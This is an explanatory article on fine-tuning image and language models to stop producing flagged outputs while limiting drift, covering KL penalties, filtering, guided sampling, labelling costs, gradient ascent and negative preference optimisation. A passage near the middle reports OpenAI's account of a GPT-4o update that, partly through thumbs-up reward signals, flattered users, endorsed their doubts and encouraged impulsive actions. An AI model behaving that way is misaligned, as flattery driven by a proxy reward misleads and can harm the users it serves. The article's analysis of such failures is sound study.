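# Fine-tuning generative models away from flagged outputs while keeping them close to the original

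## The task and its basic terms

Generative models are programs that produce new images, text or sound resembling the examples they were trained on. A trained model often produces some unwelcome output, such as offensive sentences or blurred pictures. One remedy is to have people flag the bad outputs in a batch and then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further, until it stops producing outputs like them. It is hard to do this without damaging the model's other abilities.

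If a face generator sometimes draws hats, a user can flag the faces with hats, and fine-tuning must then remove the hats and leave everything else alone. Tiwary, Guha and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Adapt then Unlearn* with StyleGAN2, an image generator they had trained on 30,000 celebrity photographs. They used a classifier in place of a user to sort 1,000 generated faces into those with hats and those without. After fine-tuning, the number of hats in a fresh batch of 15,000 faces fell by about 94 per cent, though the same classifier did the counting, so any hat it could not recognise went uncounted. The pictures also got somewhat worse. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of reference images, and lower is better. The fine-tuned generator scored 9.45, while one trained from scratch on hatless photographs scored 6.35.

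The model before fine-tuning is the *original model*, and θ0 stands for its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Flagged outputs* are samples that people or a classifier have marked as unwanted. *Accepted outputs* are those that reviewers let pass or chose as replacements. *Drift* is any change from the original model to the fine-tuned one, whether measured in the weights or the outputs.

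### Three kinds of model, and what likelihood means in each

The likelihood of an output is the probability that the model produces it or, for images, the probability density the model assigns to it. Removing an output means lowering its likelihood, so it matters whether that likelihood can be computed.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator D gives each image a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be real. The two train against each other on the objective

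min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] for real x + E[log(1 − D(x))] for generated x

where E means the average. The discriminator improves by scoring real images high and generated ones low, and the generator improves by producing images that score high. A GAN does have a distribution over images, but only an implicit one. To find the likelihood of a given face, one would have to track down every list of random numbers that leads to it, and nobody can do that for a large network. Tiwary and colleagues fall back on an estimate from the discriminator's score.

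A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. To train the model, one adds a known amount of noise to a real image and has the network predict what was added. The likelihood is again intractable, but its logarithm has a computable lower bound, called the evidence lower bound. This works well for ordinary training, because raising the bound guarantees a higher minimum for the log-likelihood. The bound is much less useful for removal, which tries to lower the likelihood of flagged outputs. *Selective Amnesia* (Heng and Soh, 2023) points out that one can lower the bound without lowering the likelihood.

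Language models are the easy case because the likelihood of an output can be computed exactly and training can lower it directly. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues, 2024) describes them as statistical models that assign probabilities to sequences of words. A generative language model usually assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens so far, and the likelihood of a whole sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If three successive tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the sequence has likelihood 0.01.

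### The ideal result

Suppose a generator produces four types of output, A, B, C and D, in 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of cases, and users flag type D. The ideal is the original distribution with D cut out and the rest scaled up to fill the gap. Each remaining share gets divided by 0.9, which gives 44.4, 33.3 and 22.2 per cent. In general, if p0 is the original distribution and Ω the flagged region, the ideal distribution q is

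q(x) = p0(x) / (1 − p0(Ω)) outside Ω, and q(x) = 0 inside it.

Why this one, out of all the distributions that avoid D? The usual answer goes through KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

The sum runs over all outputs. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Among all distributions that never produce D, the rescaled one has the smallest divergence from the original.

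| Distribution | A | B | C | D | KL(this‖original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| Ideal: rescaled | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% | 0% | 0.105 |
| All of D's share goes to A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 0.112 |
| Only A survives | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.916 |

KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. KL(original‖ideal) is infinite, because the original produces D a tenth of the time and the ideal never does. A method that penalises the divergence in this direction therefore gives complete removal of D an infinite penalty.

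Kong and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, apply the same ideal to the distribution of the training data, while Tiwary and colleagues apply it to the distribution of the generator's outputs. These distributions differ wherever the original model misrepresents its training data. A user who has the model but not the data can only aim for the ideal based on the generator's distribution.

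Deleting the flagged examples from the training set and training again does not always stop a model from producing flagged outputs. Kong and Chaudhuri give a small counterexample, in which a bell curve is fitted to samples from a standard normal distribution and everything more than 1.5 from the centre is flagged. Refitting without the flagged points gives a narrower curve, but it still has tails in the flagged region because the model can only produce complete bell curves. With plenty of data, it would put about 4 per cent of its samples there, down from 13. Some unwanted outputs, such as blurred images, may also be artefacts of the model with no counterpart in the data to delete.

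The ideal can change how often unflagged features appear, because features are correlated. Suppose half of all generated faces are men, 10 faces in 100 wear hats, and 8 of those 10 are men. Removing the faces with hats and rescaling leaves 42 men in 90 faces, or just under 47 per cent. The proportions among hatless faces are unchanged, but the generator now draws men less often. Keeping the share of men at half requires a different target, probably one that replaces each face with a hat by a similar face without one. Rescaling is also impossible when a model takes prompts and every output for some prompt is flagged, because there is nothing left to scale up. Somebody then has to choose a replacement, and Heng and Soh's method lets the user do so.

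### The general objective

Nearly all the methods for this task minimise some version of

L(θ) = R(θ) + λ · D(θ, θ0)

Here θ is the full list of the model's weights during fine-tuning, and θ0 is the same list for the original model. R is the *removal loss*, which gets smaller as flagged outputs become less likely. D is a distance between the current model and the original, not the discriminator above. The *penalty strength* λ, written as β in some papers, is a positive number that sets how much D counts relative to R. Setting λ to zero would leave only the removal loss, while a very large λ means the model barely changes. Some methods instead use a constraint, minimising R while keeping D below a fixed limit.

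The methods differ in their choice of D. A *weight penalty* grows as the weights move away from their original values. The simplest is the sum of squared changes, Σ(θi − θ0,i)², over every weight i. An *output penalty* grows as the model's outputs or output probabilities move away from the original model's. The usual choice is the KL divergence KL(pθ‖p0) between the current distribution pθ and the original p0.

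Under the output penalty, the optimum approaches the ideal result as λ shrinks. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the optimum for a model that receives a reward r(x) for each output and a KL penalty for leaving the original. The best distribution is p0(x) · exp(r(x)), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To apply this to removal, let R be the probability of a flagged output. The optimum then multiplies the probability of every flagged output by exp(−1/λ) and rescales. In the four-type example, λ = 1 leaves type D at 3.9 per cent and λ = 0.2 leaves it at 0.07 per cent, while A, B and C keep their proportions of 4 to 3 to 2 at every setting. This result assumes a perfectly flexible model and a perfect optimiser, and real training has neither. A squared weight penalty has no comparable result even in theory, because it does not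 refer to outputs.

### Distance in weights and distance in outputs

Weights can move a long way while the outputs stay put. Take a tiny network with two hidden units (the intermediate quantities a network computes between input and output). It multiplies its input x by 1 for the first unit and by 3 for the second, applies a fixed function σ to each, and adds the results with multipliers 2 and −1:

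f(x) = 2σ(x) − σ(3x)

Swapping the two units, along with the weights attached to them, changes the list of weights from (1, 3, 2, −1) to (3, 1, −1, 2), a squared distance of 26. The function becomes −σ(3x) + 2σ(x), which is the same as before. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes out this identity for a layer of any width. A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the function. *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) credits the observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

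Rescaling also changes the weights without changing the output in networks that use the common ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones to zero. For example, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's output the same. According to *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026), reordering and rescaling are the main reasons why different weights can give the same function in fully connected ReLU networks.

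Reordering units is probably not much of a concern in fine-tuning, which starts at θ0 and takes small steps, so it is unlikely to swap two units outright. The opposite case, where a small change in the weights ruins the outputs, is more serious.

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that deleting a single weight can destroy a language model's ability to write. According to Apple, where the work was done, removing one weight from Llama-7B ended all meaningful output, while removing thousands of other unusually large weights, some of them larger, did only slight harm. A sum of squared weight changes would rate the second edit as the bigger change, even though it did far less harm.

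Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletions. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Setting two of OLMo-7B's seven billion weights to zero raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. Accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell much less, from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent, so output drift also depends on which outputs one looks at. The deletions had no measurable effect in five other models, but the researchers had picked those weights by size alone, whereas Yu and colleagues look for the spikes that a critical weight causes in the network's internal signals. The five null results may therefore mean only that size is a poor guide to which weights matter.

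Fine-tuning is less crude than setting weights to zero, but Subramanian and colleagues also tested training directly. When they trained only the 4,096 largest weights of the smaller OLMo-1B on the science questions, accuracy dropped from about 61 per cent to 26, which is close to guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights from the layers that contain most of the critical ones, accuracy rose to 64. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two runs trained equal numbers of weights but may not have changed them by equal amounts. It is consistent with the deletion results, though, and which weights change seems to matter at least as much as the size of the change.

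### Why a few dozen flags can damage a large model

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. It happens because different abilities rely on the same weights. The weights that help to draw a hat also help to draw hair, foreheads and shadows, so an update that makes hats less likely also changes how the network draws these.

This problem is worse when users flag only a few images. A face generator has millions of weights, and a user might flag forty images. Very many weight settings would make those forty images unlikely, but with most of them the generator would draw bad faces or hardly any variety of faces. The removal loss can't separate the good settings from the bad, because the flagged images contain almost no information about how the generator should draw everybody else. Tiwary and colleagues expect users to supply between tens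 and a few hundred flagged samples, and they name catastrophic forgetting as the risk of training on so few.

A penalty on drift is meant to supply the missing information, but it can be insufficient. In Heng and Soh's preliminary experiments with a weight penalty alone, the model gradually lost its ability to generate what it should have kept. They therefore added generative replay, which trains the model on samples from the original model to maintain its other abilities. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues' survey of the field for language models lists thorough forgetting and retained performance as requirements that may conflict.

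### Where the methods came from

Methods for removing outputs through feedback and methods for preventing forgetting developed separately. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and reward, from people's judgements of which behaviour was better. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language models in 2019. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the resulting method: train a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human preferences, then optimise the language model against the reward model. He adds that the optimisation needs a restraint because the reward is at best a proxy for what people want. Also in 2017, James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published elastic weight consolidation, a squared penalty on weight changes that is strongest for the weights most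 important to earlier tasks. They wanted to prevent forgetting altogether in networks that learn one task after another. In 2022 Kong and Chaudhuri made an early attempt to fine-tune trained GANs away from a flagged region. Work published in 2023 combined removal with protection against forgetting. Heng and Soh adapted elastic weight consolidation to deliberate forgetting, removing whole concepts rather than individual outputs, and Tiwary and colleagues built a two-stage method for GANs based on a user's flags. For language models, direct preference optimisation, from the same year, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs and measures both against the original model.

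## Deciding whether to fine-tune and collecting the labels

Besides being used for fine-tuning, labels on flagged outputs can train a filter that blocks unwanted outputs after generation, or a guide that steers the model during generation. Someone with the training data can also delete the offending examples and train a new model. Filtering and steering don't change the model's weights, so they can't cause catastrophic forgetting, and in some settings they make fine-tuning unnecessary.

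### Filtering the outputs

A filter is a classifier that checks each finished output. If the output looks unwanted, the filter discards it and the model generates another. Filtering with a perfect classifier would produce exactly the ideal distribution. In the earlier example, where a tenth of the outputs are unwanted, it would take only 1.11 draws on average for each output kept.

Real classifiers also discard good outputs. Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, filtered the outputs of a model that draws bedrooms, 12.6 per cent of which were visibly broken. Their stricter filter accepted 55.8 per cent of the pictures, and 2.3 per cent of those were still broken, so it threw away about 38 per cent of the sound bedrooms. A more lenient setting threw away about 18 per cent of them and left 4.2 per cent of the accepted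 pictures broken. A classifier is most likely to reject the sound pictures that resemble broken ones, so filtering makes those pictures rarer. If the losses fell evenly on all sound bedrooms, they would only add time, since the model can always draw another.

Users can also easily bypass an image filter once the developer has released the model's weights, as Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*. The filter is a separate program, so users can run the model without it.

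### Steering the sampling

Diffusion models build an image in many small steps, so it is possible to intervene before the image is finished. Yoon and colleagues train a small reward model r(x) to estimate the probability that a person would accept image x. They aim to sample from a distribution proportional to p0(x) · r(x). If r were 1 for accepted images and 0 for flagged ones, this would again be the ideal distribution.

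At each step the diffusion model predicts the noise ε in the half-finished image x_t, and the method adjusts that prediction:

ε̂ = ε − ω · √(1 − α_t) · ∇ log r(x_t)

The term ∇ log r(x_t) is the change to the image that would most increase the reward model's score. The number α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases, and ω sets how strongly to steer. The researchers train only the reward model, on very few labels, and leave the diffusion model's weights unchanged.

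| Unwanted feature | Flagged images used | Labelling time | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7s with a cross-stroke | 10 | under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.42% |
| Watermarks on pictures of churches | 30 | about 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.76% |
| Human faces in pictures of a fish, the tench | 30 | up to 3 minutes | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| Broken bedrooms | 100 | about 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.36% |
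| Stray text in "A photo of a human" | 100 | up to 5 minutes | 23.7% | 1.24% |

Labelling required about 100 labels for the digits, 600 for the stray text and 900 for the bedrooms. Most of the labels were for acceptable images, and adding all of those images to the training set did not reliably help. For the watermarks, a reward model trained on 30 flagged and 30 accepted images left 3.0 per cent of pictures marked, while one trained on the same 30 flagged images and about 150 accepted ones left 3.8 per cent. Training five reward models and multiplying their scores worked better. Each model used all the flagged images and a different random sample of accepted ones. One low score is then enough to count against an image, and the rate fell to 1.4 per cent before further refinements.

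The fish pictures had the opposite problem, because most of them showed an angler's face. The researchers collected labels in three rounds, using unsteered images in the first and images steered with the current reward model in the next two. This left faces in 2.2 per cent of pictures, compared with 6.8 per cent when they took the same number of labels from the unsteered model. The later rounds probably helped because they concentrated the labels on the reward model's mistakes.

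Steering can remove more flagged outputs than filtering with the same reward model, but it doesn't always take less computation. For the fish, after one round of labels, steering left faces in 17.8 per cent of pictures and filtering left them in about 30 per cent. For the bedrooms, plain steering left 4.6 per cent of pictures broken, slightly worse than either filter. Steering beat both filters only with refinements that run every denoising step four times, while the stricter filter needs about 1.8 draws for each picture it keeps.

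Yoon and colleagues did the labelling themselves and judged the variety of the steered images only by eye. Their removal rates are therefore much better supported than their claim to have preserved everything else. Measuring the removal rates alone took thousands of labels, compared with tens or hundreds for training. Like a filter, steering can be bypassed when the weights are released, because a user can run the ordinary sampling code instead.

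*GUARD* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for language models that also leaves the weights unchanged. A small classifier first checks whether a prompt concerns something the model should no longer reveal. If so, the system finds the most similar answer in the data to be forgotten and extracts the phrases that reveal the forbidden information. The model then generates its reply by searching over several candidate continuations at once, and the system deletes any candidate that ends in a forbidden phrase or in a word whose meaning is too close to one.

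Deng and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors, some of whom the model must forget. The main score is a p-value from a statistical test that compares the model with one trained without those authors, so a higher score means the two are harder to tell apart. With Llama2-7B and 1 per cent of the data to forget, GUARD scored 0.165, and the best fine-tuning method scored 0.054. The model's general usefulness stayed at exactly 0.6239, which is unsurprising because the original model answers any prompt the classifier lets through, and the classifier had trained on the benchmark's own prompts. The classifier missed up to 4.3 per cent of the reworded, adversarial or otherwise altered prompts that it should have flagged, and wrongly flagged at most 0.6 per cent of questions from general benchmarks.

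The same experiment included an idealised output filter that detects every forbidden answer and replaces it with "I'm not sure". It scored only 0.0002 because the score measures resemblance to a model that never saw the data, and such a model would give a plausible wrong answer instead of a stock phrase. The stock phrase may be good enough for an operator who only wants to remove the forbidden answers.

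GUARD suits facts and passages of text, which have identifiable phrases to forbid. It's hard to see how it would remove a rude or flattering tone. The operator must also keep the forbidden material for the system to look up, which is awkward if the law requires deleting it. On MUSE-News, a benchmark of news articles, GUARD did badly on a test of whether an outsider can tell which articles were in the training data. Several fine-tuning methods did about as badly, and Deng and colleagues caution that the test is unreliable.

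### When to change the weights

Retraining on cleaned data needs a lot of computing and access to the training data, which many users of a model don't have. Moon, Cho and Kim (2024), in *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs*, fine-tuned face generators in about ten minutes on four graphics processors. Training one of them, StyleGAN, from scratch takes about six and a half days on eight processors. Retraining also may not stop the flagged outputs, as Kong and Chaudhuri's bell-curve example showed.

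Fine-tuning makes most sense for a developer who intends to release the weights, since the change is part of what gets released. It also makes sense when unwanted outputs are so common that a filter would discard most of what the model produces. A filter is the better first step for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers and rarely produces unwanted outputs, because it is quick to build and the developer can switch it off if the labels are wrong. Park and colleagues recommend using both, with fine-tuning before release and filters kept in case new attacks get past the fine-tuning.

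### What a label leaves open

Flagging an image doesn't identify which feature of it is unwanted. Park and colleagues give the example of a naked woman in a forest. A model trained to avoid that image could lose the ability to draw women or forests. Flagging a varied set of images reduces the ambiguity, because the unwanted feature should be the only one they all share, but ten or twenty images may well share others by chance.

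A missing flag is ambiguous too. In Tiwary and colleagues' set-up, the user marks the unwanted samples and all others count as accepted. Moon and colleagues' interface works the same way, and their illustration of it shows 17 faces selected and 183 left unselected. The user may have looked at and approved some of those 183 and scrolled past others. It is safer to record which samples a reviewer inspected and to treat the rest as unlabelled.

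Reviewers also need to agree on what to look for. Yoon and colleagues listed seven signs of a broken bedroom image, including a bed that isn't a clear rectangle, bent wall lines and unidentifiable objects. They also listed flaws to ignore, such as garbled text and impossible reflections, which a conscientious reviewer would probably have flagged otherwise.

Researchers can ask labelers to look for one specific feature. Moon and colleagues had 13 people each pick out the faces with glasses from 500 generated images. The researchers averaged the latent codes (the lists of numbers from which a GAN generates images) of the faces with glasses, subtracted the average for the faces without, and took the difference as the direction that adds glasses. Averaging largely cancels out differences in background and pose, but the direction still includes any feature that usually accompanies glasses, which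 in this model was old age.

After fine-tuning, each participant compared ten pairs of faces generated from the same latent codes by the original and fine-tuned models. Participants thought only the glasses had changed in 45 per cent of pairs, saw one or two other changes in 43 per cent, and saw more than two in 12 per cent. Moon and colleagues attribute the other changes to the correlation between glasses and age. Tiwary and colleagues expect a similar problem with beards, which are closely correlated with gender. More labels of the same kind won't fix this, because the correlation is in the faces the model generates. Labels on unusual cases, such as young people with glasses and old people without them, might.

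A label can also be a pair of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. The preferred output shows what the model should keep only if the two are otherwise alike. If a reviewer prefers a short polite answer to a long rude one, the label doesn't show whether the reason was manners or length. A preference is also only a ranking, so the preferred output may still be one the reviewer would have flagged.

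### Making matched pairs

Park and colleagues produce pairs of images that differ in little except the unwanted feature. They use the editing method from *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021), introduced for tasks such as turning rough painted strokes into realistic pictures. The method adds noise to an image and then has a diffusion model remove it. Moderate noise destroys fine detail but leaves the broad composition, so the model redraws only the detail.

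To make a pair, Park and colleagues generate an image from the prompt "naked". They add noise to it, up to 75 per cent of the model's full noising schedule, then denoise with the prompt "dressed" while steering away from "naked". They run a nudity detector on both images and regenerate any pair in which the first shows no nudity or the second shows some. They made 256 pairs for nudity, though going beyond 64 brought little improvement. They then train the model on these pairs with a loss that makes it favour the dressed image over the naked one.

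A prompt influences the whole picture, so changing a word in it and generating a second image from scratch, though simpler, often changes things unrelated to clothing. If the naked woman stands in a forest and the dressed one in a kitchen, the training pushes the model away from forests too. Park and colleagues support this with example images rather than a measured comparison, but the reasoning is sound. It also explains why the amount of noise matters, since too little leaves the nudity in place, while the maximum leaves almost nothing of the original image and makes the method little better than changing the prompt. Meng and colleagues describe the general trade-off as one between realism and faithfulness to the input.

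This recipe works only if the model takes prompts and you can name the unwanted feature in one. The prompt "naked" works, but "broken bedroom" might not. For GANs, Moon and colleagues create the missing counterpart by moving the latent code of a face with glasses back along the glasses direction, then running the original generator on the new code. Any flaw in the direction affects these pairs, so the face without glasses may also look younger.

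### Rare outputs and mistaken flags

Most unwanted outputs are rare, so reviewers spend most of their time on acceptable ones. Moon and colleagues found hats on 2.1 per cent of the faces from StyleGAN. At a rate of 2 per cent, collecting 100 flagged samples takes about 5,000 reviews, or about seven hours at five seconds each. Simple visual features can be reviewed much faster. The people looking for glasses spent about 0.6 seconds per image, and at that speed the 5,000 reviews would take 50 minutes. Paragraphs of text would take longer than five seconds each. If the unwanted output appears once in a thousand samples, collecting 100 flags takes 100,000 reviews, or nearly 140 hours at five seconds each.

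Collecting further labels takes more work after successful removal. Yoon and colleagues decided against a second round of labelling where unwanted images were already in the minority, because finding about ten more among the steered images could mean looking through about 1,000 acceptable ones.

Labelling mistakes also matter more when unwanted outputs are rare. If reviewers misjudge 5 per cent of samples, they wrongly flag 245 of the 4,900 clean samples and catch 95 of the 100 unwanted ones. The flagged set then has 340 samples, 72 per cent of which are clean. A removal loss trained on this set would mostly push the model away from ordinary behaviour. The unflagged set is hardly affected, with 5 unwanted samples among 4,660.

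A second review of the 340 flagged samples takes comparatively little time, under half an hour at five seconds each. If the second reviewer also errs 5 per cent of the time, and independently of the first, about 12 false flags and 90 true ones remain, so 88 per cent of the remaining flags are correct. Assuming independence is optimistic, because two people who misunderstand the criterion in the same way will make the same mistakes. Written rules like those for the bedrooms help most with these shared errors.

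The same errors do less harm in a filter than in fine-tuning. If a classifier wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good outputs, a system that filters with it redraws slightly more often, whereas fine-tuning on those outputs changes the model itself.

Reviewers can collect flags faster if a classifier picks out suspicious samples for them to check, or if they prompt the model directly for the unwanted output. Both methods narrow what the reviewers see, because a classifier will not pass on cases it fails to recognise, and an output produced on request may differ from one that appears without being requested.

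### Thumbs-down from users

Deployed systems collect labels without paying reviewers by letting users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beside a response. These labels are the hardest to interpret. A thumbs-down may mean that the answer was false, rude, or true but unwelcome. Most responses get no click, and the users who do click may not be typical.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this kind of feedback contributed to making an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update reached all users on 25 April 2025, and OpenAI began to reverse it three days later.

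OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI does not say how much each change contributed.

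A penalty on drift cannot correct a reward that favors flattery. The optimum under an output penalty of strength λ weights each response's original probability by exp(reward/λ). If flattery adds 0.1 to the reward and λ is 0.05, the odds of a flattering response over a plain one that is otherwise as good rise by a factor of about 7.4. A larger λ brings this factor closer to 1 but never below it.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones used to decide on deployment measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because the other results were good. The trial with users was a particularly poor safeguard because such trials measure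 thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other things. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up clicks should do well on that measure whether or not its answers have improved.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It promised to give testers' impressions more weight even when the metrics are good, and to let volunteers try some updates early. The company's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target, but a click on a single response can't measure it.

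## Training on flagged outputs alone

A report of a harmful reply identifies text to remove but doesn't include a replacement. Writing a better answer takes much longer than flagging a bad one, and sometimes no better answer exists, as when the flagged text is a passage from a copyrighted novel. Researchers have therefore tried fine-tuning models on the flagged text alone. Most of this work concerns language models.

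### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training raises log pθ(y|x), the log-probability of a training text y after a prompt x. Gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards on the flagged text, so the removal loss to minimise is

R(θ) = average of log pθ(y|x) over the flagged pairs (x, y)

This loss has no minimum, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The logarithm is −6.9 at one in a thousand and −13.8 at one in a million, and it drops by 2.3 with each further tenfold reduction. For most practical purposes, the model no longer produces a text with a probability of one in a million, yet making that text a thousand times rarer lowers the loss as much as the first reduction from certainty to one in a thousand.

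The push away from flagged outputs also doesn't weaken during training. A language model gives every possible next token a score, then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get probabilities. If a flagged token has probability p, a step of gradient ascent lowers its score in proportion to 1 − p. That factor is 0.1 when p is 0.9, rises to 0.9 when p is 0.1, and stays close to 1 from then on. In ordinary training, which raises the token's score, the same factor makes the push fade as the model learns the token. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument and proves that in a simple classifier trained by gradient ascent, the weights' distance from the original grows in proportion to the number of steps.

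In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta, using gradient ascent on harmful answers. After about 200 batches, the loss on the flagged answers had passed 60, but the model still gave harmful answers to harmful questions. After about 1,000 batches, it replied to those questions with blank space and could no longer answer ordinary questions. For example, when asked which language everyone in Europe speaks, it repeated the heading "Answer".

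The early result is odd because a loss of 60 means the flagged answers had become almost impossible. A likely explanation is that the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one nearly impossible token can rule out the exact answer while slightly different harmful answers remain likely. Whatever the cause, the loss on flagged text is a poor guide to when to stop training.

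*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar collapse in the newer Llama 3.2 1B, using TOFU, the benchmark of questions about fictional authors. When asked what one author's parents did for a living, the fine-tuned model wrote "always" over and over. This counted as perfect forgetting on three standard automatic metrics.

### Adding random answers and ordinary text

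Yao and colleagues' full method adds two terms to gradient ascent. Each step updates the weights by

θ ← θ − ε₁∇L_flag − ε₂∇L_random − ε₃∇L_normal

where ∇ marks the gradient and ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ set the strength of each term:

- L_flag = Σ log pθ(y|x) over flagged answers, which is gradient ascent.
- L_random = −Σ log pθ(y′|x), averaged over answers y′ to unrelated questions. It trains the model to answer a flagged prompt with something irrelevant.
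- L_normal = Σ KL(pθ0‖pθ) over the tokens of ordinary answers to ordinary prompts. This output penalty keeps the model close to the original there.

The KL divergence in L_normal has the original model first, so complete removal of an output would make it infinite. This does no harm here because the method computes the divergence only on ordinary prompts. Yao and colleagues found that this term worked better than continuing to train on ordinary text. They also found that the ordinary prompts must have the same format as the flagged ones. If the flagged prompts are questions and the ordinary ones are passages from books, the model can learn to respond badly to every question. Because the loss rises long before the behaviour changes, they kept training for three to five times as many batches after it had risen sharply.

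The main experiment used PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of questions and answers labelled for harm. On harmful questions held out from training, three models originally gave harmful answers just over half the time. After training, the rate was between 1 and 7 per cent, with or without the random answers. The classifier that judged the answers had been trained on the same data set, and it labelled blank space as harmless. Fine-tuning on book text, with no flagged answers, reduced OPT-2.7B's rate to 16 per cent but did not change Llama 2 7B's.

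The evidence that ordinary behaviour survived is weaker. The random answers raised the quality score on ordinary questions in all three models, and Yao and colleagues conclude that they help preserve usefulness. But in two of the three, they also made the model's answers less similar to the original model's. For Llama 2, the similarity score fell from −0.69 to −1.32, while two samples from the original model score −0.42 when compared with each other.

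In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models on a Harry Potter novel, then tried to remove it from them. The share of attempts in which Llama 2 recognisably continued passages from the book fell from 81 per cent to 1 per cent or less. The new continuations were mostly a single character repeated.

Yao and colleagues accept nonsensical outputs. They argue that nonsense is the best one can expect without training on examples of good answers, and that one harmful answer destroys more trust than many good answers can build. The argument is fair for instructions for hurting people but poor for rudeness, because a blank reply is hardly better than a rude one.

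### Losses that fade as the text disappears

The simplest way to give the removal loss a minimum predates all of this. In 2019 Sean Welleck and colleagues proposed *unlikelihood training* to stop language models from repeating themselves. For each unwanted token with probability p, the loss is

−log(1 − p)

The unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to a flagged token. It is large when p is near 1 and falls to zero when p is zero. Its gradient is the gradient of log p multiplied by p/(1 − p), so minimizing it is equivalent to gradient ascent on the token's negative log-likelihood with a weight of p/(1 − p). This weight shrinks as the token becomes less likely, from 1 at p = 0.5 to about 0.11 at p = 0.1 and about 0.01 at p = 0.01.

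Unlikelihood training works better on specific unwanted tokens, such as a word the model has just used, than on whole flagged answers. Its weight is greatest for the tokens the model gives the highest probability, and many of those are ordinary words that are easy to predict from the ones before. Training against them would damage grammar before it removed the offending content. *Weighted gradient ascent*, a method from 2025, uses a similar weight, p raised to a chosen power. In Li and colleagues' tests on TOFU, it scored below negative preference optimisation in eight of nine settings.

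*Negative preference optimisation*, or NPO, is Zhang and colleagues' method. Its weight depends on how far the probability of the whole flagged answer has fallen since the start. They took the loss used in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, and dropped the preferred answer. With r = pθ(y|x)/pθ0(y|x), the ratio of the answer's new probability to its original one, this leaves

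L = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β)

The loss can't go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of log pθ(y|x) multiplied by

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r and w are both 1, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, w falls to 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18, when the flagged answer is ten times less likely, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundred times less likely.

β matters a good deal, because r refers to the whole answer. Cutting the probability of each token by 2.3 per cent is enough to make a 100-token answer ten times less likely. With β = 1 the push would by then have lost four-fifths of its strength, though the model would probably still give the same answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues, in the 2026 revision of *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, used β = 0.1, the default in a public library of unlearning methods. At that setting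 w reaches 0.18 only when the answer is ten billion times less likely, which for 100 tokens means a cut of about a fifth in each. As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

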